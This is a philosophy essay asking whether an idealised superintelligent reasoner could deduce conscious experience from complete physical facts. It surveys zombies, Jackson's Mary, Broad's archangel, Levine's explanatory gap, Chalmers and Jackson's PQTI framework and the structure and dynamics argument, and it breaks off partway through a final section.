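# Could a superintelligence deduce conscious experience from physics?

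## What would a superintelligence have to deduce?

The superintelligence would have to deduce, from the physical facts alone, that people have experiences and what those experiences are like. It is an idealisation that knows every physical fact, never reasons wrongly, and has unlimited memory, time and logical skill. It need not resemble any machine yet built.

Philosophers call such a superintelligence an ideal reasoner, and they use the idea much as mathematicians use the idea of a proof. *The Physicalist's Tight Squeeze* (Howell, 2015) draws a comparison with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody showed that every derivation of the conjecture from the axioms of arithmetic would be too complicated for any creature that could evolve. A mathematician might stop looking for one, but she would not conclude that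 the conjecture doesn't follow from the axioms.

Suppose a woman, Ruth, lies on the grass and looks up at a clear blue sky. The reasoner has a complete physical record of her, including the light that reaches her retinas, the activity in her visual cortex, and the movements of her throat and lips as she remarks how blue the sky is. The record is a third-person description, in that anyone with good enough instruments could check it and it makes no reference to a point of view. There is also something it is like for Ruth to see blue, which philosophers call phenomenal experience. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, separates it from other things people call consciousness, such as the ability to tell stimuli apart, to report on one's own states or to control one's behaviour.

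P stands for the complete physical truth about the world, of which Ruth's record is a small part. Q stands for any truth about someone's phenomenal experience, such as that Ruth is having an experience of blue. P entails Q a priori if an ideal reasoner who knows P could reach Q by reasoning alone. The reasoner may have needed any number of observations to learn P, but must get from P to Q without further observation.

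### Five achievements

"Deducing conscious experience" could mean several different things. With the record in hand, the reasoner might:

- predict what Ruth will say and do;
- work out that she will believe she has experiences;
- know that she does have experiences;
- know which physical states go with which experiences;
- know what seeing blue is like.

Prediction is the least demanding task. The reasoner can start from Ruth's physical state at noon and use the laws of physics to calculate the pressure waves that leave her mouth a minute later. It could do this particle by particle without noticing that some of the particles make up a woman or that the pressure waves are a sentence. To identify her beliefs, it has to describe the same events at a higher level and pick out the states that function as beliefs. Her belief that she is seeing blue, for example, would be a state that arises when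 light reaches her eyes, combines with her memories and other opinions, and leads her to insist she is seeing blue when somebody doubts it. Finding such states should not be very difficult for an ideal reasoner. Chalmers counts explaining these functions among the "easy problems" of consciousness, because they can be solved by specifying a mechanism that plays the right causal role.

He doubts, though, that a belief about experience consists only of its causal role. On his account, Ruth's experience of blue is part of her belief that she is having it, so a reasoner could work out everything the belief does and still miss part of the belief itself. We can therefore safely say only that the reasoner can work out that Ruth will be in a state that makes her talk, argue and plan as someone with that belief would.

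Deducing that Ruth has experiences is a further step, and philosophers illustrate the gap with the zombie, an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no phenomenal experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) describes zombies as behaving exactly like us, with some spending a good deal of time talking about consciousness. Zombie Ruth also lies on the grass and remarks how blue the sky is, for the same physical reasons, and her physical record matches Ruth's in every detail. If the reasoner has explained from the record why Ruth is convinced that she has experiences, its explanation fits the zombie just as well. To rule out the zombie, it needs either a contradiction in the idea or information that the record does not contain. Few people, if any, believe that zombies exist, but philosophers disagree about whether the idea hides a contradiction that a perfect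 reasoner would find.

Even if the reasoner works out that Ruth has experiences, it may not know which of her physical states go with which experiences. Much of what happens in her nervous system, such as the adjustment of her pupils, seems to go on without any experience, and nothing said so far identifies the activity that comes with experience. Philosophers also imagine inverts, which are physical duplicates whose experiences differ from the original's. Ruth's invert would experience yellow when she looks at the sky, but would still call it "blue." Knowing that experiences exist does not rule this out.

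*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess whether AI systems are conscious, calls the task of matching states to experiences the mapping problem. It separates this problem from the questions of what experience is and why there is any, because physicalists, many dualists and others can all agree that certain kinds of organisation go with certain experiences, and can look for the pairs together while they disagree about why the pairs hold. The approach explicitly assumes that a lawlike mapping exists and that investigation can discover it. Scientists may adopt that assumption in order to do the research, but a reasoner that claims to have *deduced* the mapping would have to derive the assumption itself from P.

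Even a finished mapping might leave something out. It would amount to a table with physical states in one column and the names of experiences in the other. The row for Ruth's present state reads "blue, as of a clear sky". Chalmers mentions Knut Nordby, a sensory biologist who worked on the physiology of colour vision although his own retinas lacked the cones it requires. (The philosopher Frank Jackson's fictional scientist Mary, who knows all the physics of colour but has never seen red, is the idealised version.) Nordby could have learned from the complete table exactly when other people see blue, but it is much less clear that he would have learned what seeing blue is like for them.

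The list runs roughly from less to more demanding, but someone can know the later items without knowing the earlier ones. Ruth may know no neuroscience, yet she easily knows that she has experiences and what blue is like, two things that look hard for the reasoner to deduce.

### Deducing and inferring

To deduce Q from P is to derive Q using only P. In Howell's example, anyone who can compare numbers can deduce that Alaska is the largest US state from the number of square centimetres inside each state's borders, with no further assumption about Alaska. Chalmers thinks that truths about water and genes follow from P in the same way, though the deduction is far longer. The reasoner identifies genes by finding whatever passes on hereditary characteristics, and once it has explained how that works, there is nothing more about genes to explain.

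Inference can also draw on bridge hypotheses, which are uncertain, revisable claims about how states in a physical model correspond to observations or experiences. One example, called B here, is that a person experiences blue whenever their visual cortex is in state N.

P includes the truth that Ruth's visual cortex is in state N, so P and B together entail that Ruth is having an experience of blue. If B is uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain too, but there is a floor under it. Whenever P and B jointly entail Q,

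Pr(Q | P) ≥ Pr(B | P).

A reasoner that knows P should be at least as confident of Q as it is of B. It may be more confident, since other bridge hypotheses can also lead to Q. A reasoner might therefore be almost certain of Ruth's experience even if it could not deduce it. The difficulty is then to establish where B comes from and whether anything favours it over a rival hypothesis on which N goes with yellow, or with no experience at all.

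Few people doubt that their friends have headaches, though nobody deduces this from particle physics. So a superintelligence that failed to deduce conscious experience from physics could still know about human experience.

### Reasoners with and without experiences

The quality of the reasoner's bridge hypotheses depends on what evidence it has besides P. If it has experiences of its own, it can find itself in the physical record, note which of its physical states accompany which experiences, and test the pattern on new cases. If it has seen blue, it already knows what seeing blue is like and only has to infer whether Ruth's state is of the same sort. That inference becomes weaker the less the reasoner's construction resembles a human brain.

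A reasoner with no experiences has only P to reason from, which includes every sentence anyone has ever uttered about consciousness. Chalmers distinguishes the third-person warrant for believing in experience, which comes from observing others, from the first-person warrant, which comes from one's own case. He allows that a physical explanation of why people report experiences may remove the third-person warrant, but maintains that the first-person warrant survives. A reasoner without experiences has no first-person warrant, so it is the strictest test of what P supports, because it cannot use its own experience as a premise.

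Philosophers disagree about whether a reasoner without experiences could exist. Some define consciousness by what a system can do, such as access its own information and report on it. By that definition, a reasoner with enough of these abilities would be conscious, so one without experiences would have to lack some of them.

### What five views predict

Physicalists hold that everything is physical. They agree that P necessitates Q, meaning that no world could have all of Ruth's physics and none of her experience, but they disagree about whether reasoning could reveal this.

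A priori physicalists think a superintelligence could deduce every truth about Ruth's experience from P. On their view, P entails Q a priori, so the idea of zombie Ruth contains a contradiction. Many add that if the superintelligence still could not imagine or recognise blue, it would lack an ability, not information. Howell notes that they can explain why the deduction looks impossible to us by saying that perhaps we do not really understand what P involves or cannot carry out the reasoning.

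A posteriori physicalists, probably the largest camp in Howell's estimate, think that everything is physical but that reasoning alone cannot get from P to Q. Many of them compare the link between Ruth's experience and her brain state to the identity of water and H2O, which people had to discover empirically. On this view, the reasoner would find no contradiction in zombie Ruth, even though she is impossible, and it would need the identity of experience and brain state as an additional premise.

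Property dualists hold that experiences involve non-physical properties, and that laws of nature connect these with physical properties. P omits those laws, so the reasoner would have to add them, and zombie Ruth could exist in a world where they were different. Some property dualists think experiences affect the brain, in which case physical laws alone will not always predict what Ruth does next. Others think experiences have no effects, in which case the reasoner can predict her every word without considering them.

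Russellian monists, named after Bertrand Russell, hold that physics describes only the world's spatiotemporal structure and dynamics, a claim the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* calls structuralism. Structure is how things relate to one another, leaving out what they are in themselves. Physics characterises mass, for example, by how a massive object resists acceleration. Russellian monists think the properties underlying this structure account for experience. They expect the reasoner to miss what Ruth's experience is like if it has only the structural record, though Chalmers suggests that a fuller description that captured those properties directly might put it in a position to know.

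Illusionists deny that phenomenal experience, as philosophers usually conceive it, exists. Chandaria and colleagues describe Keith Frankish's 2016 version, in which people do have perceptions and pains but are mistaken in thinking that these have a private, intrinsic feel beyond what a physical or functional account can explain. If illusionists are right, a reasoner that had explained Ruth's perception of the sky and her conviction that it has such a feel would have nothing further to deduce about her experience. No reasoner would have phenomenal experience in the disputed sense either, and only some would share Ruth's illusion.

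## Why do some philosophers think complete physical knowledge would leave experience out?

Philosophers who expect the superintelligence to fail rely heavily on thought experiments. For about 150 years, they have imagined investigators who know everything physical about a person, an animal or a gas, but who still don't seem to know something about experience.

### An all-calculating mind studies a brain

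The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond began his 1872 lecture, known for the phrase *ignoramus et ignorabimus*, with a mind imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. This mind knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and calculates the whole past and future from them. Du Bois-Reymond gave it what he called astronomical knowledge of a brain, meaning it could work out where each atom was or will be as reliably as astronomers work out the positions of the planets.

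Du Bois-Reymond thought complete physical knowledge of a muscle or a gland would explain everything about it except what matter and force are. He thought the same was true of a person in dreamless sleep. But even the faintest dream image would make the sleeper incomprehensible, because he thought the simplest sensation was as hard to explain as the work of a Shakespeare or a Mozart.

Du Bois-Reymond granted that a mind able to calculate everything could know which motions of which atoms accompany a stab of facial pain, so it might know which experience accompanies each brain state. It could even assemble a copy of Julius Caesar, atom by atom, as he stood at the Rubicon, and du Bois-Reymond expected the copy to have Caesar's sensations, ambitions and memories. But he thought the mind would still never understand why atoms in that arrangement feel anything.

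His main reason was that motion can only produce more motion or turn into potential energy. A mechanical cause passes completely into its mechanical effect, so nothing is left over to account for the sensation. But this assumes that the sensation is something separate from the motions. A physicalist who thinks the sensation is itself a motion of atoms in the brain won't expect any energy to be lost when it occurs.

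Du Bois-Reymond also admitted that if we understood what matter and force are, we might understand how they can feel. He called this the simplest hypothesis, though he thought we could never settle it. Russellian monists now defend something close to it. His lecture therefore gives little support to the claim that experience is non-physical, and more to the claim that a perfect calculation of motions wouldn't explain it.

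### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and sees atoms as easily as we see haystacks. Broad wanted to know whether the properties of chemical compounds follow from the structure of their atoms, as the view he called mechanism holds, or whether some properties are emergent, so that nobody could predict them without having studied samples of the compounds.

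If mechanism is true of chemistry, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through them, that the resulting gas has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves readily in water. This gas is ammonia, which has a pungent smell. Broad thought the archangel could predict how it would change the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves, but could not know that these changes would bring any smell at all, let alone "the peculiar smell of ammonia".

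Somebody who has smelled coffee and roses but never ammonia knows that smells exist without knowing what ammonia smells like. Broad's archangel can't even predict that the changes in the nose will come with a smell. So Broad thinks the archangel would lack two of the things the superintelligence would need: knowledge that people have experiences and knowledge of what those experiences are like.

Broad allowed that the archangel could know about the smell of ammonia if someone had told him of it or if he had smelled it himself. These seem to be very different ways of learning. By sniffing ammonia he would find out what it smells like, whereas from a description he might learn only that it has a smell. Broad thought the archangel was missing a law connecting the structure of a gas with a smell, which would serve as a bridge hypothesis. He could group the two together because people can pick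 up laws from their own observations or from other people's.

The exception is harder to apply to a superintelligence than it looks. P includes every conversation about ammonia and every chemistry book, so in a sense people have told the superintelligence about the smell. But to count their words as testimony, it must assume that the speakers are describing experiences, not just making sounds that their brains cause them to make. If it can't derive that assumption from P, it has learned about the smell without deducing it.

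### Martians and bats

In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958, reissued with a postscript in 1967), the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian without compassion or piety watching people commemorate an armistice. The Martian can predict every human response, including what people will say, when they will laugh at a joke and how solemnly they will stand at the ceremony. But it lacks the imagery and empathy that come from having had such feelings oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes the passage at length.

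Feigl added an explicit distinction between prediction and acquaintance. His Martian predicts human behaviour without error, whereas Broad's archangel cannot predict the smell. Feigl thought intelligence was clearly definable in physical terms, and suspected that the central puzzle about mind and body was whether sentience is too. He did not offer the Martian as a refutation of physicalism, and it isn't obvious that the Martian is ignorant of any truth. It may instead lack an ability to imagine and sympathise, like a person with no sense of humour who knows that everyone else finds a joke funny.

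In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel argued that consciousness makes the mind-body problem unlike the problem of reducing water to H2O or genes to DNA. Physical facts are objective in that creatures with very different senses can observe and understand them. Bats find their way by sonar, and a human zoologist can learn how the sonar works without ever having used it. But Nagel held that what it is like for the bat to perceive by sonar is tied to the bat's point of view, and that no amount of objective knowledge would supply it. He concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, but he did not call it false.

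Frank Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, thought bats were a poor example. Someone who has seen several shades of blue may be able to work out how a missing shade would look, and bats are difficult partly because they are too unlike us for this sort of extrapolation. But physicalists make no special claims about the power of human imagination. Jackson argued that if physicalism is true, a person with all the physical information already has the information about the experience and doesn't need to imagine anything.

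An ideal reasoner might be far better than we are at extrapolating from one experience to another, so our failure to imagine a bat's experience is weak evidence about what such a reasoner could do. Nagel's claim that experience is tied to a point of view is harder to dismiss, because adding detail to an objective description doesn't make it any less objective.

### Fred and Mary

Jackson's first example is Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everybody else. If someone blindfolds him and shuffles the tomatoes, he sorts them into the same groups again once the blindfold is off. Fred explains that he sees two colours, red1 and red2, which differ for him as much as yellow and blue do, and scientists find that his visual system does separate the wavelengths. Jackson thinks they could learn everything physical about Fred and still not know what the extra colour is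 like.

Now suppose Fred leaves his body to science and surgeons transplant his visual system into somebody else. People would be excited to find out at last what Fred had been struggling to describe. If they still have something to find out, then they didn't know everything about his experience beforehand, even though they had all the physical information.

Jackson was careful to say that he wasn't complaining that we don't know what it is like to *be* Fred. Fred knows that it is he himself who is seeing the colour, and nobody else can know that in the way he does, however much they learn about him. Jackson's complaint was about a quality of the experience. (Philosophers call such qualities qualia, hence his title.)

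Jackson makes the same point with ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies vision through a black-and-white television. She learns all the physical information about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky, including how light acts through the nervous system to make someone say that the sky is blue. She could have Ruth's complete record. Jackson counts physics, chemistry and biology as physical information, along with the functional roles of brain states, meaning what causes them and what they cause. Then Mary leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. It seemed "just obvious" to Jackson that she would learn something about the world and about our visual experience of it.

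The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains why Mary became much more famous than the archangel. Broad has no further argument against a physicalist who insists that the archangel would know the smell of ammonia. But a physicalist who insists that Mary knew what red was like all along has to explain why she seems to find out when she leaves. Jackson preferred Mary to zombies for a similar reason. Some people sincerely deny that zombies are possible, and he hoped fewer would deny that Mary learns something.

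The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) in which 82% of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. But nobody, including the respondents, has complete physical knowledge. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar argues that we may be ignorant of physical facts from which Mary could deduce what red is like, in which case we should put little weight on our confident verdict about her. Tom McClelland turns this into a dilemma for Jackson's defenders. If they can't give an independent reason why a completed science wouldn't entail the facts about experience, we shouldn't trust the story. If they can, that reason refutes physicalism by itself and the story is redundant.

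The dilemma is a little too neat, since a story can help people see a reason that they would otherwise miss.

Mary also learns two things at once. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separates them with a character called Marianna, who moves from her black-and-white room to one with abstract paintings and coloured furniture, but no pictures of the sky. Marianna now knows what it is like to see blue, red, green and yellow, but until she goes outside she can still wonder which of these colours other people see when they look up on a clear day. A superintelligence that had somehow acquired the experience of blue would be in Marianna's position until it matched the experience to Ruth's brain state.

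### From missing knowledge to missing facts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the knowledge argument roughly as follows:

1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
2. So she knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
3. There is some knowledge about human colour vision that she lacks before her release.
4. So there are some facts about human colour vision that she does not know.
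5. So there are non-physical facts about human colour vision.

A weak version of the argument concludes only that Mary lacks some knowledge, so some knowledge is not physical knowledge. The strong version also concludes that there are facts she doesn't know, so some facts are not physical. Only the strong version contradicts physicalism.

One can accept the weak version and reject the strong one. Suppose John is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice, and has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam and still say "I am in Venice." When he realises where he is, he learns something, but many philosophers would say he already knew the fact that John is in Amsterdam and now knows it in a new way. Mary, too, might come to know in a new way a fact she already knew.

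The superintelligence's prospects depend more on the weak version. If it can't reason from P to what Mary learns, its deduction is incomplete, even if physicalism is true. But perhaps Mary failed to deduce it only because her human reasoning is limited. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore adds a separate claim, that nobody could deduce what she learns from the complete physical truth by reason alone. Giving Mary the archangel's mathematical powers makes that claim easier to test in imagination but doesn't prove it.

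Physicalists dispute several steps of the argument. Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything, and says we underestimate what complete physical knowledge would let her do. He argues that if someone showed her a blue banana, she could scan her own brain, recognise the state that goes with seeing blue, and realise that the banana was the wrong colour. Jackson's defenders answer that she may have to see blue before she can connect the experience with what she knows, in which case she still learns something.

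David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow say Mary gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but learns no new fact. Earl Conee says she gains acquaintance, much as a person becomes acquainted with a city by visiting it. On his account, she already knew which experiences have the quality people call red, and now she knows that quality in the most direct way possible. Brie Gertler objects that physicalists have no explanation of why having an experience should be the most direct way to know it, whereas dualists do. If Lewis, Nemirow or Conee is right, the superintelligence could know every truth about Ruth's experience and still lack something that Ruth has.

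Most physicalists who reply to Jackson accept that Mary gains factual knowledge, but they say she is grasping a fact she already knew through a new concept. A few say instead that her physical knowledge was incomplete, because some physical facts can't be expressed in the language of physical science and so couldn't be included in her television lessons. These philosophers then have to explain what makes those facts physical.

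### Jackson changes his mind

More than a thousand papers have been published about the Mary thought experiment, according to *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* in The Philosophers' Magazine. Jackson himself came to side with its critics.

In 1982 Jackson argued that qualia could be epiphenomenal, meaning they have no effects on the physical world. In a Western, Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen and John Wayne's head jerks back. The projector produces both images, though the first seems to cause the second. Jackson suggested that a brain event might likewise produce both the hurtfulness of a pain and the behaviour we think the hurtfulness causes.

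If Mary's experience of red has no effect on her brain, it plays no part in making her exclaim that she finally knows what red is like. By 1995 Jackson had concluded that nobody could know about qualia if they were epiphenomenal, so something had to be wrong with the knowledge argument. One possible reply draws on his earlier view that qualia might affect other mental states. Mary's new knowledge might be a non-physical state that qualia affect. Dualists who think experiences affect the brain can also escape the objection, but they must give up the popular view that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.

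The objection doesn't identify the faulty step. In his 2003 paper *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson restates the Mary story as the claim that we can't deduce how things look to us from the physical nature of the world. He now attributes the claim's appeal to a mistaken picture of sensory experience, which he replaces with representationalism. On this view, to see a tomato as red is to represent it as having a certain objective property, and physicalists can explain both the property and the representing. When Mary says that seeing red is like *this*, the word "this" doesn't refer to an extra quality of her experience. Jackson concludes that Lewis and Nemirow were right that she gains only abilities.

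However, Mary could already represent tomatoes as red by reading that they are, and reading about red is not like seeing it. Jackson accepts that experience involves a special way of representing things and thinks physicalists can explain what is special about it. The philosopher Torin Alter doubts that they can. If Jackson is right, a superintelligence could work out from the physical record how Ruth's seeing the blue sky differs from Mary's reading about it, and nothing about Ruth's experience would be left to deduce.

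## What would a deduction of experience from physics look like?

A deduction of experience from physics would probably resemble the deductions that some philosophers think an ideal reasoner could make about ordinary things such as water. Once we know how those work, we can ask which step fails for experience.

### Finding the water

Suppose the reasoner knows the position, velocity and mass of every particle on Earth, but nobody has told it where the water is. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, think it could find out in two steps. First, it works out how matter behaves in bulk, which is mostly a change of scale. It finds, among other things, that huge numbers of H2O molecules slide past one another, settle in hollows in the ground, let light through, and pass through the bodies of animals, which die without them. Second, it uses the concept of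 water. Anyone who has this concept knows, at least roughly, that water is the clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes and falls as rain. H2O does all of this, so the reasoner concludes that H2O is water.

The philosopher David Papineau finds this pattern throughout Chalmers's work: a concept specifies a role, and we use that role to work out which physical thing to look for.

Even for water, though, P is not quite enough. P doesn't say that it is the whole story, so it leaves room for angels. It also doesn't tell the reasoner which planet it is on, and the lakes of some other planet might contain a different liquid that looks just like water. Chalmers and Jackson therefore give the reasoner four kinds of information:

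- P, the microphysical truths and the laws of physics;
- Q, which for them is every truth about experience at once;
- T, a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what P and Q require;
- I, a "you are here" marker that says who the reasoner is and what time it is.

They call the combination PQTI and claim that a reasoner who knew it could work out any ordinary truth about the natural world, such as that water covers much of this planet, without further observation.

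### Why the reasoner gets experience for free

We give the reasoner the truths about experience, even though we want to know whether anyone could deduce them, because many everyday concepts depend on experience. To know whether a tomato is red, you arguably have to know whether it causes a certain sort of colour experience in people who look at it. If the reasoner can't deduce those experiences from physics, it can't deduce that tomatoes are red either. Chalmers and Jackson think the same probably goes for water and tigers, which we recognise partly by how they look.

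Including Q lets Chalmers and Jackson ask whether experience is the only obstacle. If the reasoner can deduce all ordinary facts with Q but far fewer without it, then the obstacle is experience and not a general difficulty in deducing large-scale facts from small-scale ones. Both could accept this, although by then they disagreed about Mary.

The philosopher Terence Horgan described an earlier version of the idea in 1984 and called it "cosmic hermeneutics". Hermeneutics is the interpretation of texts, and here the text is the complete microphysical truth, from which an ideal reader works out what the larger world contains. Horgan let the reader use some empirically discovered identities, such as that water is H2O. Chalmers and Jackson think the reader can deduce these too. The difference matters because a reader allowed to assume that water is H2O could also ask to assume that pain is a particular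 brain state, and would then have no trouble deducing who is in pain.

To illustrate the deduction, Chalmers and Jackson imagine a person with a "virtual world" machine. It has a supercomputer that stores P, tools for zooming in on any region, and a virtual reality device that gives its user the experiences described in Q. In *Constructing the World* (2012), Chalmers developed this into the Cosmoscope, which also has a "you are here" marker and can simulate what would have happened in other circumstances. It seems you could settle whether a certain lake held water by using it to zoom in on the lake's molecules, look at the lake from the shore, and find out what would happen if somebody drank from it.

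Without the virtual reality device, the machine still shows the shape, weight and movement of everything in and around the lake, including the swimmers' brains, but you no longer learn from it how the water looks or how cold it feels. A superintelligence that knows only P has a Cosmoscope of this kind, and has to work out what the missing device would have produced. Chalmers and Jackson do not say in their paper whether it could, only that no argument like the one about water shows that it could.

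### Can anyone really deduce water?

In *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999), the philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that microphysics entails ordinary truths about water or life a priori. Chemists can explain water anyway, so the superintelligence's failure to deduce Ruth's experience would give us no special reason to worry about experience. The philosopher Thomas Polger points out that water matters here because nobody doubts that it is physical. If truths about water cannot be deduced from microphysics, then failing to deduce truths about something does not show that it is non-physical.

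Block and Stalnaker argue partly from the lack of definitions. Nobody has a definition of "water" that would let us deduce statements about water from statements about molecules. Chalmers and Jackson reply that we don't need one, and use the concept of knowledge to show why. Suppose Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but by luck Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he does not know it. We can see this from the description of the case alone, even though philosophers had been trying to define knowledge for four decades without success when Chalmers and Jackson wrote.

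Another of their examples is ghost heat, an imaginary non-physical substance with all the warming effects of molecular motion. P is compatible with ghost heat, and we reject ghost heat because the world is simpler without it, not because we have deduced its absence. Chalmers and Jackson agree, but they say we appeal to simplicity when we find out that T is true. A reasoner who already has T can rule out ghost heat.

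Block and Stalnaker also suspect that armchair judgements about water draw on what we have absorbed from our scientific culture. Perhaps we say that H2O is water partly because we believe the world is simple, and that belief rests on experience. Chalmers and Jackson reply that if we could also say what would count as water in a world that was not simple, our belief that this world is simple can't be what justifies our judgement. Even if we do need the belief, relying on it doesn't undermine the deduction, because the reasoner can derive it from PQTI.

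These replies are fairly good, but a harder objection remains. According to *Blocking the A Priori Passage*, the reasoner needs principles that link molecules to things like lakes, and Chalmers and Jackson can't say where it gets them without trivialising their position. They can answer that the principles come with the concept of water, but that is close to what their critics dispute. If the critics are right, the superintelligence can deduce less than Chalmers and Jackson think, since it can't deduce facts about water or experience. Showing that experience is harder to deduce than water would then take a further argument.

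### The explanatory gap

The philosopher Joseph Levine offers such an argument in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), which compares the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres. (C-fibres are nerve fibres, and philosophers use their firing as a stand-in for whatever the right physical state turns out to be.) Before people knew what heat was, they knew it as the thing that causes sensations of warmth, makes mercury expand and makes some gases rise. Physics explains how moving molecules do all this, which leaves nothing more about heat to understand.

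The claim about pain also explains a good deal. When sharp metal pierces the skin, it excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, and the person pulls away. But our concept of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about C-fibre firing seems to fit that feeling better than some other feeling. Levine called this the explanatory gap.

The same goes for Ruth. We can describe the role of seeing blue as that of the state that clear skies cause and that leads people to say "blue". The reasoner can discover that state N fills this role. But we can still ask why N comes with this experience and not the one Ruth has when she looks at a lemon.

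If we define pain as whatever fills the causal role of pain, the reasoner could deduce pain just as it deduces water. Some a priori physicalists accept this, but Levine mentions an example of Block's that makes the definition harder to accept. Suppose the people of China were organised so that they stood in the same causal relations to one another as the parts of a mind in pain. By this definition the nation would be in pain, but it seems possible that the nation would feel no pain.

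Levine also borrows a contrast between heat and pain from the philosopher Saul Kripke. When we think we are imagining heat without moving molecules, we are actually imagining something else that feels hot. We can't say the same when we imagine pain without C-fibres, because anything that feels like pain *is* pain.

Perhaps the link between brain states and feelings is a brute fact. Physicists don't derive the strength of gravity from anything deeper, and few people object. Levine replies that experience arises only in highly organised systems, where such a brute fact would be odd. That gives physicalists a reason to be uncomfortable, but property dualists who believe in basic laws linking brains to experience expect brute facts there. Levine admits that he has no general theory of when we are entitled to demand an explanation.

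His aliens are more relevant to the superintelligence. They behave as we do when we are hurt, but have hydraulic nervous systems in which D-valves open where our C-fibres would fire. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, the aliens don't feel it, but they do if pain is *either* the firing of C-fibres *or* the opening of D-valves. Observations of humans fit both hypotheses equally well. A reasoner that understood why the firing of C-fibres hurts would know which of their features mattered, and could check whether the D-valves shared them. Without that explanation, it could have a perfect table matching human brain states to experiences and still not know how to extend it to the aliens.

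Levine did not conclude that physicalism is false. Papineau goes further in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, saying that the impression of a gap comes entirely from an intuitive conviction that dualism is true. This may explain why humans find the link between physics and experience puzzling, but it does not give the superintelligence a way to deduce that link.

Other physicalists say that identities don't need explaining, since nobody asks why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. Chalmers and Jackson answer that someone who knew what Clemens's parents called him, and what name he put on his books, could deduce that he was Twain. Similarly, someone who knew enough about DNA and heredity could deduce that genes are made of DNA. They argue that if pain is C-fibre firing but nobody could deduce this from the other facts, then this identity is unlike any other they know of, and plays the same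 role in explanation as a basic law of nature. Some a posteriori physicalists accept that the identity is unique. They therefore agree with dualists that the reasoner needs an extra premise, but disagree about what the premise describes.

### Structure and dynamics

Levine shows that we can't see how a deduction would go, but an ideal reasoner might see what we can't. Chalmers has an argument meant to rule this out. Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, quotes a version by the philosopher Torin Alter (2016), which runs roughly as follows:

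1. Every physical truth is purely structural.
2. Purely structural truths allow us to deduce only more purely structural truths.
3. Some truths about consciousness are not purely structural.
4. So there are truths about consciousness that nobody can deduce from the complete physical truth.

"Structural" here includes dynamics, or how the structure changes over time. If the argument works, extra intelligence won't help, because the reasoner starts with the wrong kind of information.

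Chalmers supports the first premise by looking at how physics describes things. Physics gives the positions of particles and fields in space and time, and characterises properties such as mass and charge by mathematical quantities and their effects on one another. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new rules for how they change, but both still described structure and change.

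Mărăşoiu objects that "a bowl of cherries is on the table" is a physical truth, since cherries and bowls are physical objects, but nobody can fully translate it into the language of fundamental physics. If failing to translate a truth were enough to establish dualism, we would have to be dualists about bowls of cherries.

A defender can restrict the first premise to microphysics, which is where the superintelligence starts anyway. But if the truth about the cherries is not structural and the superintelligence can still deduce it from microphysics, then something non-structural follows from structure, and the second premise is false. Chalmers and Jackson's treatment of water suggests a reply. Perhaps the superintelligence can deduce the truth about the cherries only if it also knows how they look and taste, in which case the non-structural part of that truth is experience. This is plausible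 for the redness of a cherry. It is less plausible for the bowl, but what makes something a bowl may just be its shape and what people do with it, and these look like structure.

Stoljar has attacked the second premise more directly, arguing that relations among parts can settle what a whole is like in itself. If three stars stand at certain distances from one another, the group has a triangular shape whatever exists outside it, so its shape is an intrinsic property deduced from relations. Defenders of the premise reply that the shape is just the distances between the stars, so the reasoner has not reached a new kind of property. This seems right, but it means that "structural" has to cover any property that consists in relations among a thing's parts. Someone who thinks an experience is a very complicated property of this sort can then accept the second premise and reject the third.

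A priori physicalists reject the third premise. Chalmers defends it by arguing that once we have explained how a brain discriminates, reports and controls, we can still ask why experience accompanies any of this. His opponents think that the question only seems to remain. Experiences plainly have some structure, since orange is more like red than like blue, so the premise requires them to have something beyond structure. The best-known reason to think they do is that Mary seems to learn something, and anyone who doubts that she does will probably doubt the premise too. *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness* (Lewtas 2014) makes a related argument with the same weakness, that the physical consists entirely of extrinsic properties whereas consciousness involves some intrinsic ones.

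Mărăşoiu thinks the argument properly targets only physicalists who believe that a future science will close the gap, since a priori physicalists reject the third premise and a posteriori physicalists already accept the conclusion. That matters for refuting physicalism, but whether a superintelligence could deduce experience from physics depends only on whether the conclusion is true.

### The slugs and the tiles

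Perhaps we don't yet know the relevant physical facts. Nagel suggests that we might be like the early Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. Chalmers replies that a better physics would still describe structure and dynamics, so the same argument would apply to it. But this reply works only if the missing facts are structural.

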